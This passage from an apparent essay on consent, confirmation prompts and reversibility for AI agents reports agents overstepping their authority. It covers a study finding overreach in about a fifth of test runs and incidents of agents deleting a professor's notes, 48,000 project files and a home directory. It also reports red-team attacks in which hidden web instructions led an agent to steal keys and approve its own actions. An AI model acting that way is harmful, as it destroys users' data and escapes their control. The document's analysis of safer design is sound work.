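Anthropic's current documentation sets out such a check. To clear a block, the user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that Claude will overwrite, so "You can force-push" isn't enough. An approval covers only one action unless the user says it's a standing one. This is a good rule, and a message that satisfies it is ordinary consent given before the action, which the classifier only has to recognise.

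Newer test results look better for auto mode. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) reports an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands that researchers had planted, while the classifier caught 89 percent. The 11 percent it missed can't be compared directly with the earlier 17 percent, since a planted command may be easier to recognise than an overeager one. The study suggests that auto mode is safer than asking people who approve nearly everything, but a classifier that blocks far more harmful commands than a person would can still allow things the user never agreed to.

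It's also doubtful that being in auto mode counts as consent. The first time a terminal session starts in auto mode by default, Claude Code shows one notice with a link. A user who never changed the default has taken no active step to agree to it. Users can also turn on auto mode while trying to approve a single command, since some permission prompts offer "Yes, and switch to auto mode". Choosing that option changes how Claude Code handles the rest of the session.

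Auto mode has two other weaknesses for irreversible actions. It encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, although the Lisbon request requires one. And if a user says "don't push", the classifier enforces this only while the message remains in the conversation. Compaction can remove it, as may have happened to Summer Yue's instruction about her inbox. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

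### Switching off every prompt

The flag "--dangerously-skip-permissions" gives the broadest permission. The first time someone uses it in an interactive session, Anthropic shows a warning and asks them to accept responsibility for what Claude does without permission checks. Claude Code records the acceptance and skips the warning in later sessions. A run without an interactive terminal shows no warning.

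Rules that forbid an action or explicitly require Claude to ask first still apply. If Claude tries to delete something like the user's home folder with a standard delete command, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown and blocks the command if nobody answers. Refusal is the right default when a timer runs out. Users can remove this protection too, with the setting CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS.

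Accepting responsibility for Claude's actions isn't the same as agreeing to them. If Claude deletes a database, the user's acceptance of responsibility may settle who bears the loss, but the user still never agreed to the deletion. Similarly, people who hire a car accept responsibility for damage to it without agreeing to the damage.

The flag can still be reasonable in isolated environments, such as a container without internet access, and Anthropic says to use it only there. If the container holds only copies of the user's files, the worst outcome is losing the container, and the user can understand and accept that in advance. On a laptop with family photos and a logged-in email account, the flag covers more possible losses than anyone could consider before pressing Enter.

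### How often agents exceed their authority

Some users give an agent broad technical access and rely on their instructions to set the limits. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, an October 2026 paper from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, tests how well agents keep to such limits.

The researchers built 286 tasks from their 44 real cases. For each task they recorded the user's request, what would count as completing it, and at least one action that would go beyond the request. In one task, the agent has to diagnose a programming error and may consult a forum, but the user hasn't authorised it to post there from their account. The test environment didn't block the forbidden actions, and a simulated user was available to answer questions. The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, in three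 harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs.

Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent across individual combinations of model, effort and harness. A model judged the runs, and a human reviewer agreed with 97 of 100 of its decisions about authority.

This doesn't mean that agents overstep in a fifth of everyday jobs. The researchers built each task around a known way of overstepping and added some pressure to do it. But the pattern is still worrying for anyone who relies on instructions alone:

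- More reasoning made almost no difference, with rates of 19.3 percent at low effort and 19.1 percent at high effort.
- In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9 percent of runs when doing so would cause direct harm and 20.8 percent when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance.
- Ordinary pressures led to more overstepping than malicious instructions planted in the agent's materials (23.5 versus 17.6 percent).

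Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, effort and type of task. Asking may have helped, or agents may have been more careful in some runs and so both asked more and overstepped less. But 14 percent is still high for agents that had contacted the user, probably in part because asking about one action doesn't stop an agent from taking another. The harness should therefore enforce the limits of a standing permission instead of relying on the agent to remember them.

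### The case for and against

The best argument for standing consent is that people are entitled to delegate. People who are free to make a decision are also free to hire an assistant, set up a standing order or let a friend choose the restaurant. An agent that asked anyway would override a decision the user had already made. Repeated questions also dull people's attention, so dropping the needless ones may make them read the others more carefully. Sometimes only advance permission can help, as when the refund amount drops at midnight while the traveller is asleep.

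Irreversible actions make the case harder. If a permission to sort photos is too broad, the user notices the mess, withdraws the permission and moves the photos back. If a permission to delete photos is too broad, the user may not notice until the photos are gone, and withdrawing the permission then doesn't bring them back.

People also tend to grant too much permission. In the study by Wu and colleagues, 97 percent of participants agreed at least once to share data that a task didn't need. Michael and Roesner point to earlier research showing that people grant too much when prompts overwhelm them. Prompts often offer "always allow" at this point, so a user who picks it may mainly want the prompts to stop.

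These are strong objections to broad permissions but not to narrow ones, such as a standing order at a bank. An agent's software can support valid consent in advance with five features:

- **A specific scope.** The permission names the action and what it applies to, in terms that the harness can check.
- **Limits on the loss.** There should be a limit for each action and one for the total, because a hundred small losses can add up to a large one.
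- **An expiry date.** The user's plans and the company's terms may both change, and people forget what they have permitted.
- **A visible record.** The user can see every active permission and each time the agent has used it.
- **Easy withdrawal.** One step ends the permission everywhere, including in old sessions, before the next action runs.

### "Always allow cancellations"

Suppose the traveller asks the agent to cancel a hotel in Porto. The preview shows a full refund, and the buttons are "Yes", "No" and "Yes, and always allow cancellations". The traveller presses the last one. Three weeks later they write "Cancel my Lisbon flight", and the agent guesses that they mean the one on 3 March. The "always allow" rule covers the cancellation tool, so the harness runs the call without another confirmation and the traveller loses €280.

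At most, the traveller consented to cancellations like the Porto one, where the target is clear and the refund is full. They took an active step by pressing the button, and cancelling a flight is a cancellation, but the only example in front of them at the time cost nothing. They hadn't agreed to a limit on losses, or to let the agent choose between two bookings.

A better button would let the traveller set terms like these:

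> Cancel travel bookings without asking me if my request matches only one booking, I lose no more than €50 on it, and my losses under this permission stay below €100. This permission ends on 31 March.

The harness can check all of this with ordinary code, as long as the search returns every matching booking and the company states the refund. "Cancel my Lisbon flight" matches two bookings, so the agent has to ask which one. "Cancel my flight on 9 March" matches one, but the traveller would lose €280, so the agent has to ask before cancelling. If the traveller wants to cancel a €90 train ticket with a €60 refund, the agent can do it immediately and report the €30 loss. After three such cancellations the traveller has lost €90, and the agent would have to ask before making a fourth.

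The terms won't cover everything. If cancelling the train ticket would also cancel a hotel in the same package, the harness should ask even though the loss is only €30, because the traveller set the terms with single bookings in mind.

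## Why people approve without reading

Suppose the harness holds the cancellation, shows an accurate preview with the date and the €120 refund, and limits the approval to this call. The traveller has already approved eleven other requests that afternoon. They press "Cancel the 3 March flight" within a second, go back to their email, and find out a week later that they cancelled the wrong trip.

The traveller replied after seeing the preview and before the agent acted. If consent requires only a fair opportunity to understand, they consented. But the confirmation was supposed to catch mistakes like this one, and it didn't. The opportunity also stops being fair when previews come too often, since nobody can read every preview from an agent that shows three a minute.

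Rubber-stamping is approving something without judging it. One cause is approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with many similar prompts. People also approve prompts they never learned to interpret or think they can't refuse. These problems need different remedies.

### How a click becomes a habit

Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, describe habituation as a form of learning in which a person's response to something weakens with repeated exposure. After an approval prompt turns out to be harmless fifty times in a row, the user learns that reading it is a waste of time.

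Approving requests without reading them is usually harmless, which makes the habit hard to break. A user who approves a harmless request without reading it gets the same result as one who reads it first, only sooner. The habit causes damage only when a request is harmful, which is rare, and a user who discovers the damage a week later may not connect it to the habit.

According to *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013), people develop "scripts" for familiar warnings, which let them respond with less attention. With an agent, the script might be to type a request, wait for the confirmation box and press Enter. At first, pressing Enter is a separate decision. After enough repetitions, the user has in effect decided on the whole sequence when they type the request. A second "Are you sure?" box only adds another Enter to the sequence.

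"Are you sure?" is a poor question even for a user who stops to think about it. The traveller is sure they want to cancel a Lisbon flight but mistaken about which one. The question makes them consider whether they want to cancel, when they should be checking the flight's date.

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues devised an experiment that produces habituation within minutes. Paid online workers had five minutes to answer as many pop-up boxes as they could. A line in each box showed how many they had dismissed so far, and only the "Yes" button worked. After a while, the "No" button began to work, and the line changed to an instruction to press it to finish the study early.

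In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues varied how often people saw a dialog box before its text changed to give a new instruction. With a plain box, more repetition cut the share of people who responded to the new instruction to about a third. When Busse and colleagues repeated the experiment, people took a median of 9.3 seconds over their first box and 2.0 seconds over their twentieth. Speeding up was sensible while the boxes had nothing new in them, but people kept going at that speed when the text changed.

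Busse and colleagues summarise studies by Anderson, Vance and others, who used functional magnetic resonance imaging to measure brain activity as people looked at security warnings. Visual processing activity dropped once people had got used to a warning, and a study that followed people for a week confirmed this. Someone used to a prompt may therefore approve it while barely taking it in, in which case better wording won't help much.

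### Prompts that people never learned to read

Users bring habits from other software to an agent's first prompt. *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a version looked like a software licence agreement, the more often users accepted it. They were less likely to accept when the wording was polite or the buttons presented the decision as voluntary, although social psychology research had suggested the opposite.

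Böhme and Köpsell conclude that people had got used to dialogs that block them until they accept, and accepted this one blindly. Some users may also have thought they had no choice, since refusing a licence agreement usually means not getting the program. The polite versions might have reminded them that they could refuse. On either explanation, an agent's prompt shouldn't look like a licence agreement and should make clear what happens if the user refuses.

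People can also overlook a prompt without being used to it. In 2011, Android phones listed an app's permissions, such as reading text messages, just before installation. Users had to accept them all or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and interviewed 25 others in person. They asked the interviewees to install a coupon app on their own phones and then describe the permissions page they had just passed.

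Of the 24 people whose attention could be judged, 4 had looked at the permissions. Another 10 hadn't looked but knew the page listed them, and the other 10 didn't know it did. In the survey, a similar share, 17.5 percent, said they had looked at permissions the last time they downloaded an app.

Three of the people who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped, as one would expect from habituation. One woman had gradually stopped worrying about location access because so many of her apps asked for it. But habituation from reading the list can't explain the ten people who had never noticed it. Two of those ten had never read the page because they thought it contained legal terms.

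Reading the list wouldn't have helped most people much. Each person in the survey answered three questions about what particular permissions allowed, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. One permission, which let an app make phone calls, appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money". Thirty people knew it allowed calls, and 27 thought it let the app charge their credit card. Felt and colleagues suspect people relied on the large headings and gave less attention to the smaller text below. An agent's preview could fail in the same way if it put the exact date and refund below a vague heading such as "Update your travel plans".

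A fifth of those interviewed could describe a time they had cancelled an installation because of the permissions it requested. Prompts like these do protect a minority of users, but far fewer than one might assume from a log full of approvals.

Windows had a similar problem with User Account Control, which asks the user before a program gets an administrator's powers. Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov (2010) studied 45 users and found that 69 percent didn't use it correctly. All 45 worked from an administrator account, and 91 percent didn't know why an account with fewer powers might be safer. In a shorter paper on Windows Vista, Motiee and colleagues reported that most participants didn't understand the prompts or consider them carefully.

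Many users of coding agents can't program. They may see a long command and two buttons, and they can't judge the command however carefully they read it. Making the box flash or forcing them to wait would only annoy them. They need a preview that describes the command's effect in words they know.

### Better behaviour without better understanding

The design of a warning affects whether people heed it, as browser warnings show. When a browser can't be sure that a connection to a website is private, it usually shows a full-page warning and lets the user leave or continue. *Improving SSL Warnings*, by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, cites field data in which Firefox users heeded nearly 70 percent of these warnings and Chrome users only 30 percent.

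According to a later field experiment, the design of the warnings accounted for a third to a half of the difference between the two browsers, though the browsers may also attract different people. When Google briefly used a version of Firefox's warning in Chrome, the share of warnings that users heeded rose to 44 percent.

Felt and colleagues then designed a new warning for Chrome. They replaced the technical terms with a short statement that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information. They made the safe choice a bright blue button and moved the option to continue behind a link marked "Advanced". After Google released the design, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37 to 62 percent.

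Many more people left risky pages when they saw the new text, but their understanding of the risk hardly improved. Felt and colleagues collected 7,537 responses to short surveys about the threat, the data at risk and the chance of a false alarm. People understood the source of the threat slightly better with the new text than with others, but understanding remained poor with every text tested.

That's a good result for a browser, because leaving the page is nearly always the safer choice. But an agent's harness often has no way to determine which answer is right. Making "Keep the flight" bright blue and hiding the other option would prevent some mistaken cancellations, but it would also deter some travellers from making cancellations they wanted.

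The design of a dialog can make people more likely to approve. Machuletz and Böhme (2019), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, tested cookie dialogs on 150 university students. When the button for accepting everything was highlighted, students accepted more, remembered their choice less accurately and regretted it more often. A large blue "Approve" beside a small grey "No" would probably have the same effect when an agent asks for confirmation.

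Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) randomly varied the cookie banners shown to people while browsing. Users accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the design didn't push them to, and they were less likely to choose an option if it took extra clicks to reach. Many closed the banner without choosing anything, and survey respondents were confused about what closing it does. If a user closes an agent's approval box, the harness should treat this as a refusal and tell the user it has done so.

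### What the 93 percent figure shows

In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 93 percent of permission prompts. It said the repeated clicking leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

In the blog post *The Agent Permission Prompt Has a Habituation Curve*, Pan writes that users hesitate and read on the first day, but that by the second week they approve more than 95 percent of prompts and no longer consent "in any meaningful cognitive sense". Pan compares this with Chrome's connection warnings, which users clicked through 70.2 percent of the time in a 2013 study.

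Pan may be right that many users approve without reading, but an approval rate can't show this. A browser warning appears when the software detects a possible problem, whereas Claude Code also asks about ordinary commands. The user wants most of those commands to run, so even someone who reads every prompt carefully should approve most of them.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful. A careful user refuses all 20, along with 5 percent of the harmless ones, perhaps because they'd prefer a different approach. Another user reads nothing and refuses 7 percent of all requests at random. The table compares them with a third user, whose error rates match those of participants in Hossain and colleagues' study who saw only a short description of each action.

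| User | Harmful requests refused (of 20) | Harmless requests refused (of 980) | Share of all requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 20 | 49 | 93.1% |
| Refuses at random | 1 or 2 | About 69 | 93.0% |
| Like people who saw a short description | 9 | About 82 | 90.9% |

The careful user stops every harmful request and the random one stops almost none, but their approval rates are practically the same. The reason is clear from the formula:

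```
approval rate = 1 − h × c − (1 − h) × f

h = share of requests that are harmful
c = share of harmful requests the user refuses
f = share of harmless requests the user refuses
```

If 2 percent of requests are harmful, catching all of them instead of none lowers the user's approval rate by only two percentage points. A small change in how often the user rejects harmless requests can hide that drop completely.

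The 93 percent approval rate would prove that users were approving some harmful requests only if more than 7 percent of requests were harmful, because users refuse only 7 percent. Nothing suggests that so many of Claude Code's requests are harmful.

There's also some evidence that people do read. Anthropic collected some of its 52 examples of overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, so those employees had noticed something. But other examples were discovered only afterward, and Anthropic's employees probably know more about Claude's mistakes than most users do.

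Better evidence of rubber-stamping comes from the Anthropic study that Hyrax reported, in which paid testers caught only 13.6 percent of planted dangerous commands. A user who refused 7 percent of commands at random would catch 7 percent of the dangerous ones, so the testers did about twice as well, which is still very poor. They may have been less careful than people protecting their own files, but they were at least being paid to do the task.

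### How to tell whether users are reading

The most direct test is to plant harmful requests. The harness occasionally shows a preview of an action the user clearly wouldn't want, such as cancelling a flight they've just said they're keeping. It never carries out the planted action, even if the user approves it. The user's unsafe approval rate is the share of these requests they approve.

This rate isn't enough on its own, because a user could reduce it to zero by refusing everything, so Hossain and colleagues also measured the share of legitimate requests that people approved. In the example above, the careful user approves none of the harmful requests and 95 percent of the harmless ones, while the random user approves 93 percent of both. When the two rates are the same, the user's answers don't depend on what the agent is asking.

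People in that study who saw only a short description fell in between. They refused 45 percent of the unsafe requests and about 8 percent of the benign ones, so they were using some of the information. Many real users are probably like this, and may look at the tool's name and skip the rest.

A few planted requests can help show whether a user reads before approving. Someone who refuses 7 percent of requests at random has only about a one in 600,000 chance of refusing five out of five planted requests. Someone who catches 45 percent of planted requests has about a 2 percent chance of refusing all five. Refusing all five is therefore good evidence that the user reads, provided the requests weren't too easy to spot.

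Planted requests have to be rare, because people who meet a bad request every few minutes will look more alert than they would be in ordinary use. In a larger experiment by Busse and colleagues, 1,236 participants had to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed "Unknown". Some participants saw an "Unknown" message about half the time. Others saw twenty good messages first, and then an "Unknown" one about once in twenty. With the plain box and no money at stake, the second group's rate of wrong acceptances was 16 percentage points higher.

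Users should also know that the harness sometimes tests them with fake requests, such as one to delete their photos. Otherwise such a request would alarm them, and once they discovered it was fake, they might start treating real dangers as tests.

Decision times also help, and the harness can record them without showing anyone a fake request. Böhme and Köpsell used the time people took to respond, and whether they opened the online help, to distinguish considered answers from automatic ones. If a preview has forty words and the user approves it in half a second, they haven't read it. A longer delay is less conclusive, because the user may have been doing something else.

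A quick approval can be fine, since a programmer who has seen the command that runs their tests a hundred times can recognise it at a glance. Comparing one user's approval times across different requests would be more informative. A user who spends a second on the familiar test command and ten seconds on an unfamiliar deletion is probably reading, while one who spends a second on both probably isn't.

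An approval rate that rises over several weeks is hard to interpret. The user may have become careless, or may have learned to give clearer instructions, so that the agent makes fewer bad proposals. "Always allow" rules should lower a careful user's approval rate, because they remove the safest prompts and leave the riskier ones. If the rate stays at 93 percent after a user adds these rules, the user could be paying less attention than before.

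Reading every request takes time, which is another reason to measure what users catch and not just tell them to be careful. At the median speeds in the study by Hossain and colleagues, 1,000 requests would take about four and a half hours with the short description and nine hours with the consent ledger. Pan points out that users who refuse a request often have to do the work themselves, which is what they wanted to avoid. Many people will reasonably decide that they don't have time to read everything, and the agent's designers should plan for that.

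### Designs that hold attention

Designers have tried to make prompts harder to approve without thinking. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues first tested several designs on people who had no reason to expect a test. They paid people to review online games, and 2,277 of them reached a game that seemed to need a Microsoft plugin. The website showed what looked like a Windows installation box. The box named the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some people and as "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", with zeros in place of two letters, for others.

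The researchers then tested most of the same designs in the experiment with the repeated pop-up boxes. The table shows both results.

| Design | Installed the suspicious software on first sight | Followed the new instruction immediately, after many repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain box | 61% | 14% |
| Important line highlighted in yellow | 39% | 15% |
| Animated highlight and a five-second delay | 31% | 59% |
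| User must move the mouse across the important line | 36% | 58% |
| User must retype the important line | 32% | 73% |

Highlighting worked well the first time people saw the box, but once they had seen it many times, it was no better than plain text. A yellow warning that works in a short study may therefore not keep working for users of agents, who see the same prompt every day.

A forced delay worked better in this test, but a longer delay isn't necessarily more useful. In another experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues asked people to give a game extra permissions. Raising the delay from five seconds to ten made people less likely to agree to suspicious permissions, but it deterred them from agreeing to harmless ones just as much. The extra wait seems to have made some people give up rather than read more carefully.

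The two remaining designs make the user do something with the important text. In the 2014 study, only these two kept their effect as repetition increased. Busse and colleagues later retested the mouse movement and got a less encouraging result. The table gives the share of people who followed the new instruction the first time it appeared, calculated from the counts Busse and colleagues published for both studies.

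| Boxes seen before the change | Plain box, 2014 | Mouse movement, 2014 | Plain box, 2019 | Mouse movement, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 58% | 28% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 58% | 22% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 55% | 15% | 37% |

In 2014, people did not seem to habituate to the mouse movement. In 2019, its effect faded with repetition, although after twenty boxes people still noticed the change more than twice as often as with a plain box. The median time also fell from 32 seconds on the first box to under 5 seconds on the twentieth. People may have learned to sweep the mouse across the line automatically, without reading it.

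Retyping is harder to do without reading, because the text differs each time. It also stays slow, and Busse and colleagues report that many people found it annoying. These experiments all lasted minutes, so they can't show whether retyping would still work after a year of daily use.

If users always confirm by typing the same word, such as "yes" or "delete", they will soon type it automatically. If they instead have to type a detail that changes from one request to the next, such as the name of the file or the date of the flight, they have to look at it at least briefly.

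People can still make a bad decision after looking at the text. In the plugin experiment, 31 of the 96 people who had to retype the suspicious publisher's name went on to install the software. When the researchers later asked who the publisher was, 23 of those 31 correctly picked "Miicr0s0ft" from a list, so they had noticed the name and installed the software anyway. In pilot tests, people who did this often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. They needed to know why the name was a problem, which they couldn't have learned by looking at the box more carefully.

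Changing a prompt's appearance can also reduce habituation. In the brain-imaging studies, activity dropped less when the warnings kept changing their look. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a new design made people more alert, but the habituation came back when they saw the old design again. An agent that rearranged its buttons every day might keep people alert, but it would also cause mistakes. It's better to save an unusual design for unusual requests, so that users can take a changed appearance as a sign that the request is unusual.

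People also pay more attention when a mistake brings an immediate penalty. In the University of Bonn experiment, some participants earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each good message they accepted, and lost everything they'd earned if they accepted a bad one. This reduced the rate of wrong acceptances by 12 to 14 percentage points. Participants who lost more money on their first mistake were also slightly more careful afterwards.

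An agent can't fine its users, and users often discover real losses too late to learn much from them. But planted requests could provide some of the same feedback. If the harness immediately told the traveller, "You just approved cancelling a flight you said you wanted to keep. This was a test, and nothing has happened," they would probably read the next few previews more carefully. The effect might not last, and the experiments with money provide little evidence about a warning that costs users nothing.

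All of these designs, even a fuller preview, make the user work harder. When Hossain and colleagues asked people to rate their workload, the average score was 27 for the short description and 43 for the consent ledger. Each session lasted only about 20 minutes, and after a whole day of such previews, people might well skip the parts that had helped them. Retyping and forced delays therefore make sense only for a few irreversible actions.

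The Lisbon cancellation is a good candidate because it's rare and final. The harness could make the traveller copy "3 March" from the preview before the button works. This might remind them that they meant the other trip, but a hurried traveller could copy the date without thinking. It would be safer for the harness to ask for the date before showing the preview, as a voice assistant might, and compare the answer with the pending call. The traveller could then expose the agent's mistake without having to notice it.

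## Which actions should wait for a confirmation

Since users can't study every preview, the harness needs a way to decide which actions are worth a question.

### When a question pays for itself

A question always takes some of the user's time. It helps only if the agent was about to do something unwanted and the user notices. On average, asking pays when

```
p × L × d > c

p = chance that the user doesn't want the action
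L = what an unwanted action costs the user, after any recovery
d = chance that the user catches the mistake in the preview
c = cost of asking
```

Suppose the traveller asks the agent to cancel a flight on a named date. We assume that 2 percent of such cancellations are mistakes, each of which loses €280. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw a short description refused 45 percent of unsafe requests and took a median of 16.3 seconds to decide. If we apply those figures here and value the traveller's time at €30 an hour, asking for confirmation costs about €0.14 and saves an average of 0.02 × €280 × 0.45 = €2.52, about 18 times its cost.

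If the airline would reinstate the booking for €5, the same question would save less than €0.05, so it wouldn't be worth asking. The table shows two more cases.

| Case | p | L | d | Average saving | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight named by date | 2% | €280 | 45% | €2.52 | €0.14 |
| The same, but the airline reinstates bookings for €5 | 2% | €5 | 45% | Under €0.05 | €0.14 |
| Agent guesses between two flights | 50% | €280 | 45% | €63 | €0.14 |
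| Flight named by date, with the consent ledger as preview | 2% | €280 | 76% | €4.25 | €0.28 |

The consent ledger takes twice as long to read as the short description, but the extra time is easily justified here. It would not be justified for the €5 loss, where even the short description takes too long to read.

These conclusions don't depend much on the exact numbers. With the short description, asking for confirmation before cancelling the €280 flight is worthwhile if more than about one in 900 cancellations is a mistake. Real travellers may be less alert than volunteers who saw a bad request half the time, but asking is still worthwhile if they catch one mistake in forty.

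The cost of asking is the least certain number. Sixteen seconds covers reading the preview but not getting back to what the traveller was doing. If the interruption also takes away five minutes of concentration, the question costs €2.64, slightly more than it saves. So it matters a lot when the agent asks and how many questions it puts into one interruption.

### What the formula leaves out

Users also refuse actions they wanted. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers turned down 8 percent of benign requests with the short description and 14 percent with the ledger. If each wrong refusal takes ten minutes of the user's time, wrong refusals add about €0.41 to the average cost of a question with the short description, three times the cost of reading the description. The Lisbon question is still worth asking, but a question about a possible €40 loss no longer is. Cloudscape recommends that when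 a user declines an action, the agent explain how to do it by hand, which reduces the time lost to a wrong refusal.

L should also include losses to other people, which a user in a hurry may overlook. If an agent sends a client list to the wrong address, the clients lose their privacy even if the user loses nothing.

Extra prompts also make people less attentive to later ones. Suppose the agent asks about every harmless change, and the traveller's chance of catching a mistaken cancellation falls from 45 to 15 percent. The Lisbon question then saves €0.84 instead of €2.52, so the extra prompts cost the traveller €1.68 per cancellation, on top of the time spent reading them.

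If the user approves everything, d is close to zero and no question is worth the interruption. The agent still should not delete the database without asking. The harness should block the action, improve the preview or find a way to make the action reversible.

The formula also doesn't determine whether the agent has permission. Sending someone's private letter might do them very little harm on average, but whether to send it is still their decision. In practice, the formula and the question of permission usually lead to the same choice, because a request that leaves something important open also makes a mistake more likely.

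### Making the action reversible

A better preview raises d, which helps only if the user reads it. Reducing L helps even if they don't. Software has several familiar ways to do this:

| Method | What happens | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The agent writes the email and the user sends it | The user sends it without reading |
| Delayed sending | The harness holds the email for a while before sending it | Nobody looks in time |
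| Trash folder | The harness moves files aside instead of erasing them | The agent, or an automatic clean-up, empties the folder |
| Version history | A service keeps earlier copies of each file | The copies expire, or the agent can delete them too |
| Sandbox | The agent works on a copy, and the user accepts the changes later | A link or a password leads out of the sandbox to the real data |

Saving an email as a draft keeps the decision with the user, since it isn't sent until they press "Send". Delaying the email is weaker, because it goes out if the user does nothing, and silence isn't consent. A delay works best as a safeguard for something the user has already agreed to.

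Even then, a delay may not replace the question. Suppose the harness holds the Lisbon cancellation for a day, and the traveller would catch nine out of ten mistakes in that time. The average loss from a mistake falls from €280 to €28, but asking still saves €0.25 on average and costs €0.14. For most emails, though, a delay is probably enough.

Cloudscape distinguishes simple authorization for reversible changes from additional confirmation for permanent ones, and suggests a "Revert changes" option beside completed actions. In one example, the agent asks before adding a label to a server and mentions that the user can easily reverse this. By the formula, the agent could usually add the label without asking and show an option to revert it.

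The agent should reserve its confirmation requests for actions that cannot be made reversible, such as paying a stranger or publishing a password. A harness can delay these actions, but once the money has gone or someone has copied the password, there may be no way to undo them.

### The professor's notes and the 48,000 files

All of this depends on somebody knowing whether an action is reversible. Two incidents from the autumn of 2026 show how hard that can be to determine.

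On 4 November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in some old lecture notes. He came back from lunch to find that Claude had deleted the autumn syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law, according to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026). Baude recovered everything from Dropbox's version history.

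It's unclear what went wrong because, as Cross points out, neither the model nor the software that gave it access to the files is public. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes the agent blaming its "own carelessness", which is weak evidence of the cause.

Dropbox's version history greatly reduced the loss. Suppose rewriting the notes would have taken 200 hours, or €6,000 at €30 an hour, while restoring them took ten minutes, or €5. Without the version history, asking before the deletion would be worthwhile even if only one such deletion in 10,000 was a mistake. With it, asking would be worthwhile only if more than about 6 percent were mistakes, even though the delete command could have been the same.

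The other incident ended worse. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, a developer reported in a Reddit post that has since disappeared that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. Cross adds that the developer had told the agent to modify only a copy, and that nobody has independently verified the account.

SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains how the deletion likely happened. The agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained junctions, Windows links that look like folders but point somewhere else. It treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. The French article *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* attributes the deletion to a script the agent had written.

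If the account is accurate, the agent was trying to follow the instruction but mistook what it was deleting for a disposable copy. It wouldn't have asked first even if told to "ask before anything irreversible", because it believed the deletion was harmless.

The project had a git history, but it was on the same computer, and the deletion damaged it beyond recovery. Reddit users criticised the developer for having no remote backup. That's fair, although people without backups most need the agent to ask. Baude's copies survived because they were stored where Claude couldn't delete them.

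Attempts to undo a mistake can also destroy things. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to reverse an error.

The harness should therefore check a few facts before it treats a deletion as reversible:

- Where the files really are, after following every link.
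- Whether a recent copy exists that the agent has no means of changing.
- How long that copy will last, and whether anyone has ever restored files from it.

If the harness can't determine whether the deletion is reversible, it should treat it as permanent. Even a small doubt justifies this. Suppose the airline's €5 reinstatement works 95 percent of the time and the traveller loses the full €280 otherwise. The average loss from a mistake is then €18.75, and asking saves about €0.17, which is again more than it costs.

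### Magentic-UI's action guard

Checking the surroundings of every action would be slow, so agents usually start by sorting actions into types. Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, can browse the web, run code and work with files. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe its "action guard", which handles each action according to a label that the developer has given to that type:

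- **Always irreversible**, such as uploading a file. The user has to approve it.
- **Never irreversible**, such as scrolling down a page. It runs immediately.
- **Maybe irreversible**, such as clicking a button. A language model judges whether to ask the user.

It is sensible for ordinary code to handle the clear cases and the model to handle clicks, which might open a menu or buy a ticket. But the labels describe the type of action and not its surroundings. A model that judges a deletion from the proposed command could make the same mistake about junctions as the agent that wrote the command. Magentic-UI reduces this risk by running code in a container, where a bad script can reach much less.

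Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people each use the system for an hour, on tasks that included ordering a pizza. Six thought the agent didn't need approval to add items to a shopping cart. Four specifically wanted to approve payments, and individual participants mentioned emails and subscriptions. This roughly matches the formula, since removing a pizza from a cart takes seconds. But two participants preferred more approvals than strictly necessary, so they wouldn't miss an important decision. The harness should let users like these lower the threshold.

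The team also tried 24 attacks on the agent, such as fake update windows and web pages with hidden instructions. None succeeded with the default settings. With the protections switched off, hidden instructions got the agent to steal private keys and to log in to its own interface and approve its own actions. The results don't show how much the action guard contributed, because the default settings also included containers and a browser without the user's passwords.

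### Checking progress during a task

An agent may also ask a question to catch an error before building on it. If each step of a ten-step task has a 90 percent chance of success, the agent gets all ten right only about 35 percent of the time. When a step goes wrong, a user who checks only the final result has to find the first mistake and wait while the agent redoes everything after it.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out when to ask in such a task. They mention earlier work by Horvitz, who used expected utility to decide about single events, much like the formula above. Their own model handles a whole sequence:

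1. For each step, it takes an estimate of the agent's chance of success and of the time needed to check, diagnose and redo the step.
2. For each possible next checkpoint, it adds up the time to check the result and the expected time to trace and repair any error since the last check.
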